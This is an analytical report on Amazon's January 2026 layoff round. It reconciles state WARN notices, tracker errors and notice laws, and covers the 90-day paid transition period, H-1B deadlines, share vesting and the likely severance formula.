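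The list gives 4,880 people, 79% of whom worked in shops. CaliforniaWarn, a website that compiles the state's notices, lists 4,865 people in 42 filings and puts them all under retail trade. The seven smallest office entries add up to exactly the 15 missing people, so the site probably leaves out entries of five people or fewer. That omission is minor, but the site also combines shop and office workers, so a reader who took 4,865 as California's part of the January round would overstate it almost fivefold.

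California's list also puts East Palo Alto in Santa Clara County instead of San Mateo County, and the Poway shop in Riverside County instead of San Diego County. These mistakes affect totals by county but not totals by city.

California's list has no job titles, so it can't show whether Amazon cut the same mix of engineers and managers there as in Washington. The January corporate notice in Washington, where Amazon has its main headquarters, covered more than twice as many people as California's list.

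### Virginia

The public entry from Virginia Works (2026), the state's workforce agency, lists 691 Amazon employees in Fairfax, Franconia, Lorton, Alexandria and Falls Church. Their proximity to Amazon's second headquarters (HQ2) in Arlington might suggest corporate layoffs, but the entry does not specify what kind of work they did.

The full letter behind that entry settles the question. Amazon (2026) told state officials on 28 January that it was "shutting down operations" at five sites, and attached a list of job titles for each. Added together, they come to this:

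| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Retail store associates | 508 |
| Food production associates | 159 |
| Retail store managers | 23 |
| Senior manager, grocery process support | 1 |
| **Total** | **691** |

The site codes also follow the same pattern as those of the California shops. Only the last job in the table sounds like it might be office work, and Amazon listed that person at the Fairfax shop. The Virginia notice is therefore evidence of at most one corporate layoff.

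The separations were to begin on 27 April, a day earlier than in most other states. Amazon wrote that it was giving the employees at least 90 days' notice, which is correct if it told them on 27 January, the day it announced the closures. It also said it did not plan to send further notices unless the state asked, so a later filing is unlikely to show how many of the 691 found other jobs at the company.

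#### The Arlington headquarters

Amazon declined to say how many employees in Virginia would lose their jobs in the corporate layoffs. Matt de Ferranti, the chair of the Arlington County Board, had held preliminary conversations with the company and thought the layoffs were unlikely to affect a significant number of people at HQ2, where about 8,500 people worked at the time, Virginia Business reported on 28 January. ARLnow had previously found that the October round had little effect on HQ2.

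Amazon does not seem to have filed a corporate notice for Arlington afterward. The tracker warnact-io lists Arlington's filings by date and shows none from Amazon between a notice another company filed in August 2025 and one from March 2026. Layoff Alert, another tracker, lists an Amazon closure affecting 247 people in Sterling, about 20 miles away. But those layoffs took effect on 30 January 2026, so Amazon must have planned them well before the January round was public.

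The lack of a notice does not rule out hundreds of layoffs at HQ2. If HQ2 had lost the same share of its staff as Amazon's corporate workforce worldwide, about 4.6%, some 390 people would have lost their jobs, fewer than the 500 that would normally require a federal notice at a site of this size. De Ferranti's statement is stronger evidence, since a county official would probably consider 390 layoffs significant. But he was passing on what Amazon had told him at an early stage, and his forecast covered only Arlington. Amazon has another corporate office in Herndon.

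Later HQ2 headcounts appear to confirm the forecast. ARLnow's *Amazon’s HQ2 workforce increases slightly, despite company-wide layoffs* reports about 8,500 employees in spring 2026, up from 8,330 at the end of 2024. Janney (2026), in *Amazon’s HQ2 hiring stalled in 2025*, reports nearly 8,500 on 1 April.

These figures are much less useful for the January round, however, because most corporate employees who got notice in January were due to stay on the payroll until late April. A count at the beginning of April could include all of them. Most people in the October round had reached their separation date by then, so the headcount is decent evidence that the October round did little to reduce Amazon's workforce in Arlington. Testing de Ferranti's forecast about January would require a headcount from May or later. It would also need to separate layoffs from hiring, because Amazon was advertising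 about 500 open jobs at HQ2 in April.

HQ2 was also growing much more slowly than Amazon had promised. The company originally expected 25,000 jobs there by 2030, then moved the date to 2038, and in 2025 it lowered its stated confidence of reaching that number from "high" to "moderate". Janney reports that Amazon created no jobs there in 2025 that qualified for Virginia's hiring grant, after 293 in 2024. Amazon may have had less reason to cut jobs in Arlington because it had hired fewer people there than planned. That could help explain why Arlington had relatively few layoffs, if it did.

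### New Jersey

Amazon's New Jersey notice covers 871 people, with an effective date of 28 April. Layoff Alert gives 240 people for the notice and places them in "Passaic, Bergen, Monmouth, Hudson, Statewide". Daily Voice's *Amazon, Blue Cross Among Biggest NJ Layoffs In Early 2026* (2026), which draws on the state's records, lists each place separately and gives 240 for Passaic County alone.

The error probably arose because Passaic comes first in the state's entry, and a program that collects notices automatically could easily attach the first number to the whole list of counties. WARN Firehose's *WARN Act Layoffs in Statewide, New Jersey* includes what is evidently the same notice three times, once with 871 people, once with 240 and once with none.

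The state's entry has no job titles, but the locations are a good guide to whether these were shop workers or corporate staff. Amazon had four shops in New Jersey, all Fresh supermarkets, according to News 12's *Amazon to close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh locations* (2026). New Jersey 101.5 (2026) gives their addresses, which can be matched to the counties in the notice.

| Place in the notice | People | Fresh shops closing there | Most likely group |
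|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen County | 417 | Lodi and Paramus | Shop staff |
| Passaic County | 240 | Woodland Park | Shop staff |
| Monmouth County | 141 | Eatontown | Shop staff |
| Hudson County | 44 | None | Corporate staff |
| Statewide | 29 | None | Remote corporate staff |

On this reading, 798 of the 871 were shop staff and 73 were corporate employees in the January round.

The case for the 44 people in Hudson County rests mainly on Amazon's earlier notices. In 2023 Amazon gave notice to 93 corporate employees, 55 at one site and 38 who worked remotely, according to ROI-NJ's *Yes, Amazon is laying off 93 employees in N.J*. Layoff Alert places the 55 in Jersey City, which is in Hudson County. The New Jersey Department of Labor's *2026 WARN Notices* lists another 72 Amazon employees in Jersey City for the October round. One group in Hudson County and a second with no fixed location would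 fit this pattern well.

This doesn't quite prove it, because Amazon has other kinds of workplace in New Jersey, including warehouses, and some of the 73 could have worked in those. The figures for the counties with shops are uncertain too. Passaic County's 240 is higher than the number for any of the 33 shops that Amazon listed individually in California, Pennsylvania and Virginia, where the largest had 215. Without the job titles, it is impossible to tell whether the Woodland Park shop had a lot of staff or the notice includes some people who worked elsewhere in Passaic County.

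Local reporting has mostly attributed the layoffs in the notice to supermarket closures. Magic 98.3's *Amazon Closes Fresh and Go Locations, Eliminates Over 1,800 Jobs* (2026) links all 871 job losses to the closures, even though its breakdown includes a county without a shop. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon to lay off nearly 1,000 Philly-area workers* (2026) is more careful and reports that the "vast majority" of those affected worked in northern counties with Fresh shops.

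A search for Amazon's name can also miss corporate staff at companies it owns. The state's October list has 67 people at Audible, Amazon's audiobook company in Newark, under Audible's name. Their layoffs took effect on 26 January 2026, the day the 90-day period ended for most people in Amazon's October round, so they may well have been part of that round.

### How many shop workers lost their jobs?

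Amazon closed 72 shops. GeekWire counted 57 Fresh and 15 Go shops, while Wahba's article lists 58 and 14. Notices from seven states cover about 55 of the shops and roughly 7,600 people. The New Jersey figure in the table leaves out the 73 people who were probably corporate staff.

| State | Sites closing | People |
|---|---|---|
| California | 22 | 3,855 |
| Pennsylvania | 6 | 983 |
| New Jersey | 4 | About 798 |
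| Maryland | 5 | About 742 |
| Virginia | 5 | 691 |
| Washington | 11 | 401 |
| New York | 2 | 115 |
| **Total** | **55** | **About 7,585** |

The Pennsylvania figure comes from a state filing that The Philadelphia Inquirer broke down by shop, from 127 people in Willow Grove to 205 in the Northern Liberties district of Philadelphia. The Maryland figure comes from the Miami Herald.

The New York figure is less certain. It combines 71 people in Oceanside, from LayoffTracker, with 44 in East Setauket, from Layoff Alert. Both trackers list the sites as closures but don't identify them as shops. They were very probably Fresh shops, because the layoffs took effect on the same date as most of the other shop closures, and Amazon filed the Oceanside notice on the day it announced those closures.

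Washington's sites were much smaller than the others, averaging 36 people each compared with 175 in California. Some may have been Go shops, which are convenience stores without checkout lines and should need fewer staff than a supermarket.

The national total is uncertain because it depends on the size of the other 17 or so shops. The closures affected about 8,200 people if those shops were as small as the Washington sites, and about 10,600 if they were as large as the California supermarkets. Both figures are more than half the number of job losses planned for the January round, but they include anyone who found another position at Amazon.

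Most of the shops closed on 1 February, five days after the announcement. Those in California were to stay open for another 45 days because of the state's rules on layoff notices, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Amazon to close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh physical stores*. Since the separations were not due until late April, most shop workers outside California still had a job for almost three months after their shop closed. Amazon said it was trying to find them other roles at the company, including in its warehouses and delivery network. It planned to turn some of the shops into its Whole Foods Market supermarkets.

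## Why do state filings cover only part of the 16,000?

Public WARN notices cover about 3,400 of the 16,000 corporate roles cut in the January round. The rest were abroad or in American offices with no known public notice.

| Notice | Corporate employees | Share of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2,198 | 13.7% |
| California | 1,025 | 6.4% |
| New York | 135 | 0.8% |
| New Jersey (probable) | 73 | 0.5% |
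| **Total** | **3,431** | **21.4%** |

Excluding New Jersey, where the split between office and shop staff is inferred, the total is 3,358, or 21.0% of the 16,000. Counting all 871 people in the New Jersey notice as corporate would raise the share to 26%, but most of them probably worked in supermarkets.

The New York figure may be too low. The notice covers 135 people at 1440 Broadway in Manhattan, according to Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon’s job reduction plan*. That story was based on the New York Post's *Amazon’s latest round of sweeping layoffs hit hundreds in New York* (2026), whose source said that another 165 people in New York had lost their jobs and that their records would appear within weeks. In late April, Newsweek's article in the Miami Herald still mentioned only the 135. The source may have been wrong, or Amazon may have concluded that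 it didn't have to file for the others. Adding all 165 would raise the share of the 16,000 covered by state filings to only 22.5%.

A figure near one fifth is plausible. Only about 14% of Amazon's corporate employees work in the Seattle region, so most of the layoffs were bound to be elsewhere.

### When does a layoff need a notice?

Layoff-notice laws apply only to companies above a certain size, and several states set a lower minimum than the federal government does. Amazon is far above all of these minimums.

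| Law | Notice required | Layoffs within 30 days that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | 60 days | 500 people at one site, or 50 if they are at least a third of its staff |
| Washington | 60 days | 50 people in the state |
| California | 60 days | 50 people at one site |
| New York | 90 days | 250 people at one site, or 25 if they are at least a third of its staff |
| New Jersey | 90 days | 50 people in the state |

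The federal rule can leave out hundreds of layoffs at a site as large as Amazon's second headquarters in Arlington, which has about 8,500 employees. A third of the staff would be more than 2,800 people, so a layoff there would meet the 500-person test first. Virginia had no stricter law of its own, so Amazon could have laid off 499 people there, or 5.9% of the staff, without sending anyone a WARN notice.

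At the worldwide rate of 4.6%, an office would need almost 11,000 employees before its layoffs reached 500. Very few Amazon offices are near that size. The one-third test mostly covers sites that close or lose most of a large team, so an evenly spread cut of 16,000 jobs could affect most American offices without triggering the federal law.

*Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments*, Smolyn's article about the October round, misstates this rule. It gives the federal minimum as 50 employees at a single site and leaves out the one-third condition. If that were the rule, the lack of a corporate notice for Arlington would suggest that fewer than 50 people lost their jobs there, when it actually suggests only that fewer than 500 did.

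The federal law adds together smaller layoffs at the same site within 90 days, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes, so employers can't avoid it simply by splitting up a large layoff. Amazon's two rounds fall just outside that window, because their main separation dates, 26 January and 28 April, are 92 days apart. The gap is probably a by-product of giving people 90 days in each round. Counting the rounds together would hardly have mattered in Arlington, since the October round had little effect there.

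Washington's law is much stricter, as a small notice that belongs to neither round shows. Amazon reported 84 job cuts across more than 30 offices in Seattle and Bellevue, plus six remote employees, with separations from 2 to 23 February 2026 (Particle.news' *Amazon Discloses 84 Washington Job Cuts, Separate From October Layoffs*). That is fewer than three people per office, and neither federal nor California law would normally require notice of a layoff this spread out. Because Washington counts job cuts across the whole state, its January figure is probably close to complete.

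Amazon also reports some layoffs that seem too small to need a notice. Its January filings in California include an office in Irvine with one affected employee, according to LayoffTracker. The 135 layoffs in New York were fewer than 250, so Amazon had to give notice only if they made up at least a third of the office's staff or if other layoffs counted towards the total. In its Virginia letter about the grocery shops, Amazon wrote that it was giving notice under "any possible obligation", which suggests that its lawyers prefer to file when in doubt. Including small layoffs makes the California total more reliable, but the filings still don't show how many office staff were laid off in states where Amazon filed nothing for them.

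The required notice period also varies by state. Smolyn named New York, New Jersey and Maine as the states with the longest requirements and suggested that Amazon might have offered 90 days in October just to comply with them. That is plausible for those states, but Amazon gave most employees 90 days in states where the law required only 60.

### Employees outside the United States

WARN notices leave out people who work abroad, while Galetti's figure of 16,000 covered the whole company. The email that AWS sent by mistake named the United States, Canada and Costa Rica, but only as places where affected employees had already been told. Cynopsis (2026) misread the email and reported that all 16,000 jobs were in those three countries.

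Amazon confirmed that the January layoffs included Costa Rica, one of its largest hubs outside the United States, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Job Losses as Amazon Slashes Thousands in Global Overhaul*. Employees there reported getting notices from 5 a.m. on the Wednesday, and some heard from their supervisors in brief meetings. The jobs were in areas such as technology, retail support and human resources, which adds to the evidence that PXT lost staff in January. The article doesn't give the number of jobs cut in Costa Rica, and the AWS memo that confirmed cuts in Canada gave no number for Canada.

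There is at least an estimate for India. Storyboard18's *Amazon global layoffs likely to affect 500-700 jobs in India* takes its range from unnamed sources who spoke to the newspaper Business Standard. That many jobs would be 3% to 4% of the January round. The sources expected cuts in AWS and retail, and thought disappointing results from the last two or three sales events might be one reason. Weak sales could explain cuts in retail, but they are an odd explanation for cuts in AWS, which is Amazon's cloud computing business.

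India may have lost fewer jobs in January than in October, although the January round was larger worldwide. People Matters cites a November report by the news site Inc42 that Amazon had eliminated up to 1,500 roles in India, in teams including Prime Video, human resources, AWS and retail. The comparison is weak because neither the October nor the January estimate for India comes from Amazon.

The American notices, India's 500 to 700 job cuts and the disputed 165 in New York add up to between 4,096 and 4,296 people, or 26% to 27% of the 16,000. The rest still have no published location.

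#### Why Europe takes longer

In the European Union, an employer planning collective redundancies must first consult workers' representatives and try to reach an agreement with them. The talks must cover how to avoid or reduce the redundancies, so the employer can't choose everyone in advance and tell them all on the same morning. The employer must also notify the public authorities, and the redundancies normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after that notice.

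In November 2025, Amazon said it might cut up to 470 jobs in Luxembourg, where it has its European headquarters, as part of the October round. Two weeks of consultation lowered the number to 370, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon to Lay Off 370 at European HQ Amid Global Cuts*. Amazon told staff about the agreement on 12 December and planned to start contacting the people affected in early February. Chronicle.lu attributes this timetable to suggestions from the staff delegation.

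Employees in Luxembourg therefore did not learn that they were losing their jobs until more than three months after Amazon announced the October round, by which time it had also announced the January one. They should not count towards the 16,000. Those from outside Europe had three months to find new work if they wanted to stay, and Prash Chandrasekhar, a member of the staff delegation, was "almost sure" that some foreign employees would have to leave the country.

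Britain has left the EU but kept similar rules. An employer planning 20 to 99 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must begin consultation at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or at least 45 days before if it plans 100 or more. The employer must also notify the government, which publishes totals but not each company's notice. British layoffs therefore don't appear in a public list like California's.

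Galetti's memo did not name Britain or any other European country. If the 16,000 included European jobs subject to consultation, that part of the figure was an estimate, and talks could have reduced it, as they did in Luxembourg.

### Why the October and January filings get mixed up

The layoffs scheduled from 26 January to May in Washington, California, Virginia and New Jersey were part of the October round, whose 90-day period was ending, not the January round. Several news stories in January described them, including IBTimes UK's *Amazon's January Bloodbath Begins* and *Amazon Begins Largest Layoffs in Company History Today*.

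Amazon's October notice in Washington matches them exactly. It listed nine separation dates for 2,303 people, from 26 January to 26 May, according to Asianet Newsable. Another 72 people in Jersey City, New Jersey, were due to leave on 26 January. People in the January round had not received notice by that date, and their separations in these states began three months later.

Virginia doesn't fit with the other three states on the list. It was most likely included because of the closure of the Amazon site in Sterling, where the layoffs took effect on 30 January. Virginia Works (2025) dates the notice for that site 14 November, more than two weeks after the October round began, and the public entry doesn't describe the jobs as corporate. The stories also left out New York, where, according to CoStar's *These two Manhattan office buildings are set to bear the brunt*, Amazon's October notices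 covered several hundred office workers in nine Manhattan buildings. The list of four states was therefore a poor guide to where corporate staff were losing their jobs, even for October.

Separation dates don't always show which round a layoff belongs to. In Washington, the October round's separations ran until 26 May and the January round's ran from 28 April to late June, so an employee who left in early May could have been in either. For New York, LayoffTracker's *Amazon layoffs in 2026* (2026) lists nine entries, covering 287 people, with separations on 28 January, the day Amazon announced the January round. The second largest, for 77 people at 424 Fifth Avenue, is listed with a notice date of 28 October 2025. The other eight are probably from the October round too.

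Mixing up the rounds can also distort who seems to have lost their jobs. The first IBTimes UK article claims that more than 78% of the eliminated roles belonged to mid-level managers, because they were at levels L5 to L7 in Amazon's internal grading system. Those levels also include engineers who manage nobody, and only about 22% of the people in Washington's October notice had manager-level titles. The 78% figure is misleading for the October round, and it predates the January round.

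### Errors in layoff trackers

Many people look up layoffs on websites that automatically collect state notices. These sites are useful for finding a notice, but their totals for Amazon are often wrong.

WARNTracker, one such site, lists 6,834 Amazon layoffs for 26 January 2026, including 4,606 in Washington. The Washington figure is exactly twice the 2,303 in the October notice, so the site appears to have counted that notice twice. It also gives 26 January as the filing date, but Amazon filed the notices in October, and 26 January was the separation date. A reader could easily conclude that Amazon notified 6,834 people of layoffs two days before the January announcement.

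Repeated entries are also a problem in Virginia. For the last week of January, WARN Firehose's *Virginia Layoffs* (2026) estimates that employers in the state put 2,982 workers at risk, but it counts the notice for Amazon's five Virginia shops three times. The two extra copies account for 1,382 people, almost half the total. The three entries give the addresses in slightly different forms, which may be why the site's software did not detect the duplicates.

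The trackers' overall totals for Amazon also differ widely. Layoff Alert counts 10,702 affected employees from 2009 to April 2026, while LayoffTracker counts 15,757 in 2026 alone. Both totals include offices, shops and other workplaces, so neither can be compared with the 16,000.

With Washington's duplicate removed, WARNTracker's list allows a rough comparison of the two rounds. It shows 4,531 people with a separation date of 26 January: 2,303 in Washington, about 1,500 in California, 660 in New York and 72 in New Jersey. That is 32% of the 14,000 jobs in the October round, compared with 21% for the January round. The site may have repeated some smaller Californian entries, which would lower the October share slightly. The share could rise to 34% if the 287 people in New York with a separation date of 28 January also belong to that round.

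The January round probably fell more heavily than October's on other countries, or on American offices where each cut was too small to need a notice. New York's drop from 660 people to 135 is consistent with smaller cuts at American offices, particularly if the Post's source was right about the other 165. Part of the gap between the rounds could also come from Amazon describing the October cuts as a net reduction after hiring. But for that to bring the October share down to January's level, Amazon would have had to cut about 21,000 jobs before hiring, which seems too many.

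## How did the 90-day period for finding another job at Amazon work?

Most US employees in the January round stayed on Amazon's payroll for 90 days after getting notice, and they did not have to work during that time. Anyone who accepted another job at Amazon before the separation date kept their employment. For an employee on the usual terms who got notice on 28 January, the main dates were these:

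| Date in 2026 | Days after notice | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 0 | Notice arrived and the employee could stop work |
| 29 March | 60 | The federal minimum notice would have run out |
| 28 April | 90 | Employment and regular pay ended |
| May | More than 90 | Many employees' next Amazon shares were due |
| 27 June | 150 | Last day for most H-1B visa holders to find a new sponsor |

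### The day of the notice

Oneindia's *Amazon Sends Layoffs Email, 16,000 Jobs Cut Across US, UK And India* published the text of the notice, an email from Galetti. She wrote that Amazon was eliminating the employee's role, that their employment would end "after a notification period", and that they no longer had to work, starting immediately. She used almost the same words as in October.

Amazon had already restricted affected employees' badges, and Galetti suggested that anyone reading the email in an Amazon office ask Security to help them leave. Employees kept access to three internal systems on their own phones and computers: email, Chime (for messages and video calls) and A to Z (an app for pay and personal records). They had to keep their YubiKey, a small physical key for logging in. They were to receive formal paperwork by the end of the day, and then an invitation to talk to a manager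 or someone from human resources.

Some people, like the locked-out AWS security engineer, had a more confusing start. Storyboard18 reported that Amanda Goodall, a workforce strategist, wrote on X about erased calendars, inboxes that people could see but not open, and work alerts that kept arriving after people had lost their jobs. Goodall was outside the company, so her post is weak evidence of how common these problems were. But they are plausible, because Amazon was moving thousands of people off their work computers that morning.

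Galetti's email contains no instructions for finding another job at Amazon. The only job-hunting help in its main text is "external job placement support", which is for people leaving the company. She also sent answers to common questions, which may have covered internal applications. Employees could at least use email and Chime to write to hiring managers and interview by video.

### Was the period paid?

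In its public memo, Amazon offered most US employees 90 days "to look for a new role internally" but did not say whether those days were paid.

The email to affected employees is much clearer, promising "your full pay and benefits for the next 90 days". Mediaweek's *Amazon axes 16,000 corporate roles worldwide* (2026) quotes the same promise and credits Business Insider, which had received the email. Oneindia also drew on Business Insider's reporting, so the two are probably not independent sources. Oneindia's own summary is also careless, because it places the 16,000 job cuts in the US, Britain and India and leaves out Canada and Costa Rica.

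Amazon's letter to the Virginia government about its grocery shops provides better support. In it, Amazon wrote that affected employees would receive all wages and benefits due to them up to their separation date. The letter does not cover corporate staff, but its sentence about internal transfers is identical to one in the Washington corporate notice, so Amazon evidently used a template. Since the email and the letter agree, there is little doubt that the 90 days were paid.

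The meaning of "full pay" is less clear for employees who earn commission. A software engineer on a fixed salary would have kept receiving it. But the Washington job list also includes account executives, and salespeople often earn part of their income from commission. They could not close new sales while off work, and Galetti did not explain how Amazon would calculate their pay.

### How the 90 days compare with the legal minimum

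The 90-day period included the legally required notice. Dailyfly reported that Amazon told Washington State the law "requires only 60 days' advance notice" and that it was giving at least 90. Employees therefore got at least 30 days more than the federal minimum.

For example, on a salary of $180,000, 90 days of pay comes to about $44,400. About $14,800 of that is for the extra 30 days.

Where the law applied, skipping the first 60 days would not have saved Amazon much, because it could have owed workers back pay for them. In Washington, it might also have had to pay up to $500 per day of violation, and workers would have had three years to sue, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. After the October round, Smolyn noted that former employees had sued both Tesla and Twitter over layoff notice, and thought Amazon's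 approach would probably avoid such lawsuits.

How far the 90 days exceeded Amazon's legal obligation depended on where somebody worked. In New York and New Jersey, they only matched the legal minimum for large layoffs. In offices where too few people lost their jobs to trigger any notice law, Amazon provided all 90 days voluntarily.

Amazon gave employees slightly more notice than it gave the government. Employees got the news on 28 January, 90 days before the first separations, which met the promise of at least 90 days. Amazon dated its Washington filing 30 January, 88 days before the first separations.

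### Transferring, resigning or finding nothing

To cancel the layoff, an employee had to accept an internal transfer before the separation date. Under the wording of the Washington notice, the new job could start later. Somebody still waiting for an interview result on 28 April would have lost their job.

The employee also had to find a vacancy. Amazon wrote in the Virginia letter that it and its affiliates do not allow "bumping", in which a laid-off worker takes the job of a colleague with less seniority.

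Under the Virginia letter, employees would be paid up to their separation date only if they did not resign before it. The same condition very probably applied to corporate staff. The employee on $180,000 who left for another company on 31 March would have lost 28 days of pay, or about $13,800. Anyone with an outside offer in February or March therefore had good reason to ask for a start date in May.

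Employees who did not find another role at Amazon, or did not look for one, left on 28 April. Severance was a separate payment with its own terms.

### Who was not in "most"?

Galetti offered the 90 days to "most US-based employees", and Amazon has not explained who the others were. In the October memo, Amazon had made the offer to "most employees" and added that timing would vary with local laws, so the exceptions could all have been employees abroad. In January, Galetti dealt with other countries separately and still wrote "most", so some people in the US presumably had different terms.

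They probably did not have a shorter notice period in Washington, because Amazon told the state that "all affected employees" would get at least 90 days. They may have worked in other states, or Galetti may have meant people who got more than 90 days. Some employees may also have got the full notice but been unable to transfer. Amazon could, for instance, have excluded people with poor performance reviews, but none of its published documents from the January round suggests that it did. The word may also have been chosen just out of legal caution.

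Amazon made no general promise of 90 days outside the US. AWS leaders warned that some regions might have "longer timelines", according to CRN. Mediaweek reports that employees in Britain and India also received notices, but it is unclear whether these had the same terms as the American email.

#### Why did some Washington jobs last until late June?

GeekWire reported that the last separations on Amazon's Washington list were due in late June, about five months after notice. Amazon did not publicly explain the later dates, and press reports on the filing do not give the number of people who had them.

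One possible reason for the later dates is a Washington state law that took effect in July 2025. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, employers generally may not include someone in a mass layoff while that person is on the state's paid family or medical leave. The state pays for this leave for reasons such as a new child or a serious illness. Washington Employment Security Department's *WSR 26-03-045* (2026) confirms this rule and notes that it has exceptions. Amazon may have given later dates to employees who were on leave in January.

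The October round offers some support for this idea. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* lists all the separation dates in Amazon's Washington notice. Several of them, such as 5 February, 19 March and 1 April, follow no obvious pattern, which would make sense if they depended on when each person's leave ended. But 26 April and 26 May are exactly 90 and 120 days after the main date, 26 January, which looks more like a standard extension. Amazon could also have kept some people on to finish a project or hand over their work.

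Leave could plausibly explain some of the June dates, but there is little evidence that it does. Regardless of leave, Amazon had reason to list all the late dates in its first notice, because the Washington law requires another notice if layoffs run past the original schedule.

### What the separation date meant for H-1B visa holders

The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign workers for specialised jobs such as software engineering, but it ties a worker's right to stay in the country to having a sponsoring employer. After the job ends, the worker normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave. Potemkin's *The 60-Day Clock* describes laid-off technology workers, including some from Amazon, as racing against this deadline.

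US Citizenship and Immigration Services counts the 60-day grace period from the day after employment ends. It typically treats the last day of paid employment as the end date. On that basis, the grace period for an employee in the January round ran from 29 April to 27 June. Including the paid period, the employee had 150 days from the notice. If Amazon had ended the job on 28 January and paid the same money as a lump sum, the deadline would have been 29 March.

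The paid period was therefore worth more to these employees than to their American colleagues, but it still left some risk. The grace period ends sooner if the worker's permission to stay runs out first, and the agency's word "typically" leaves a little doubt about how it would treat three months on the payroll without work. A cautious person would have wanted a new employer to file the paperwork well before June.

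H-1B workers who transferred within Amazon did not need a new sponsor. Amazon might still have had to file an amended petition if the new job was in another city or had very different duties. The company has not disclosed how many laid-off employees held H-1B visas.

### Did employees lose the shares due in May?

Many corporate employees at Amazon receive part of their pay as restricted stock units. These are promises of company shares that become the employee's property, or "vest", on set dates if the person still works there. The dates vary, but May and November are common.

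Employees who left on 28 April therefore probably lost any shares due in May. This follows from how such awards normally work, but no published document about the January round confirms it, and Galetti's email did not mention shares. An individual award or a severance agreement could have made an exception. Employees should have kept any shares that vested between 28 January and 28 April, because they still worked for Amazon then.

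These dates fit Goodall's claim that some of the layoffs came just ahead of vesting periods, but they don't show that Amazon picked the layoff date to save on shares. Employees laid off in the October round also had 90 days and were still on the payroll when the November shares vested, which is some evidence that Amazon wasn't timing its layoffs around share awards.

Some employees in Washington benefited from their late separation dates. Someone whose job ended in June would normally have received their May shares, but a colleague who got the same email and left on 28 April would not have.

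### How many people found another job at Amazon?

Amazon has not published how many people in the January round transferred. WARN notices don't show it either, because they are only forecasts.

Reporting from the separation date does not provide the missing information. On 28 April, a Newsweek article carried by the Miami Herald reported that thousands of Amazon workers in four states were due to lose their jobs that day. Its numbers came from those same notices, so they included people who had since transferred and people in Washington whose jobs would last until June. The article quotes Amazon on helping shop workers find other roles, but has no similar statement about office staff.

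Amazon also seems to have promised less help than in October. Galetti wrote then that recruiting teams would "prioritize internal candidates", but she left this out of the January memo. Amazon may have kept this priority without mentioning it publicly, but it had laid off many of its recruiters in October, so fewer were left to help with transfers.

Amazon still had plenty of vacancies in Arlington and Washington State that spring, but it is unclear how many suited the people it had laid off. Galetti had promised hiring only in "strategic areas", and a laid-off recruiter or designer could not simply move into a machine learning engineer's job. Outside applicants could also compete for many of the same jobs.

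Former employees' accounts are mostly discouraging, but few concern internal transfers in this round. The most direct complaint comes from the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, when Amazon had promised to help people look for other jobs inside the company, but some former employees told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that there weren't many openings. Employees set up a Slack channel where they shared advice on finding new roles and complained about a lack of transparency.

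A transfer could be hard. Matt McClain, who was laid off in the October round, would probably have had to change both his occupation and his city. He specialised in planning for recruitment, which Amazon was cutting. He had moved from Seattle to Tulsa to care for his father while Amazon allowed remote work, and the company later ordered almost everyone back to a headquarters location. When Nickelsburg interviewed him for a story published two days after that round's main separation date, he was looking for his next job and writing a book about leadership. Nickelsburg does not report whether he had applied for other jobs at Amazon.

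People who had to look outside Amazon faced a slow job market. *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing CNBC's reporting, describes searches that once took four months and now took 12 or 18. Those cases were probably harder than average. But 90 days is shorter than even four months, so many people who began looking on 28 January would still have been looking when their pay stopped.

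## What severance and benefits were offered?

Amazon promised severance pay, outplacement services and health insurance to people who lost their jobs in the January round, but it did not publish any amounts. The severance formula was probably one week of base pay for every six months of service, up to 20 weeks. Amazon used that formula in its 2022 layoffs, and someone who lost their job there in May 2026 described the same one. Under that formula, an employee with a base salary of $180,000 would receive about $13,800 after two years at the company and $69,200 after ten.

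### What Amazon promised

In the public memo, Amazon offered health insurance benefits only "as applicable", a qualification missing from the October memo. The added wording probably didn't make the offer worse, because the email that affected staff received in October already promised transitional benefits "as applicable by country", according to Business Insider's *Read the email Amazon is sending to laid-off employees*. Company health insurance matters much less in countries with a public health service.

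The January email to affected employees, which Oneindia reproduced, was slightly more specific. Besides a "severance package offer" and transitional benefits, Amazon promised help finding a job elsewhere and 12 months of free access to AWS Skill Builder, its online training in its cloud services. The training probably cost Amazon very little, and it would have been more useful to a software engineer than to a recruiter.

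Galetti did not name the outplacement firm or say how long its help would last. In the layoffs of 2022 and early 2023, Microsoft provided 16 weeks of job placement services and Alphabet six months, as Confino (2022) reported in *Google employees join the more than 120,000 tech workers laid off*.

### The likely severance formula

The evidence for the formula comes from layoffs before and after the January round. In the 2022 layoffs, according to Confino, Amazon paid one week's base salary for every six months of service, up to 20 weeks. The American Bazaar's *Got laid off today Amazon employees share experiences after latest job cuts* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said in May 2026 that they had just lost their job at Amazon after more than nine years. The user gave the terms as "One week for every 6 months capped at 20 weeks", plus six months of insurance premiums.

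Two details make the anonymous user's account more believable, though the user could have copied the formula, which had been in the press for years. The user said they were close to the cap, which is right for nine years' service, worth 18 or 19 weeks. They also described a different health benefit from the one in Confino's article, so they were not just repeating the old terms.

Amazon also used the formula of one week per six months in a voluntary buyout around the time of the 2022 layoffs, on top of three months' pay, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Boston. The January terms had a similar structure, with 90 days' pay followed by severance. Amazon could have used a different formula in January and gone back to the old one by May, but it had no obvious reason to.

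| Length of service | Weeks of severance | Amount on a $180,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | $3,500 |
| 2 years | 4 | $13,800 |
| 5 years | 10 | $34,600 |
| 10 years | 20 | $69,200 |
| 15 years | 20 | $69,200 |

It is unclear whether Amazon rounded up partial six-month periods or paid a minimum to new hires. Base pay excludes shares, which can make up much of a senior employee's earnings. An engineer with a $180,000 salary and another $100,000 a year in shares would get the same severance as a colleague with the same salary and length of service but no shares.

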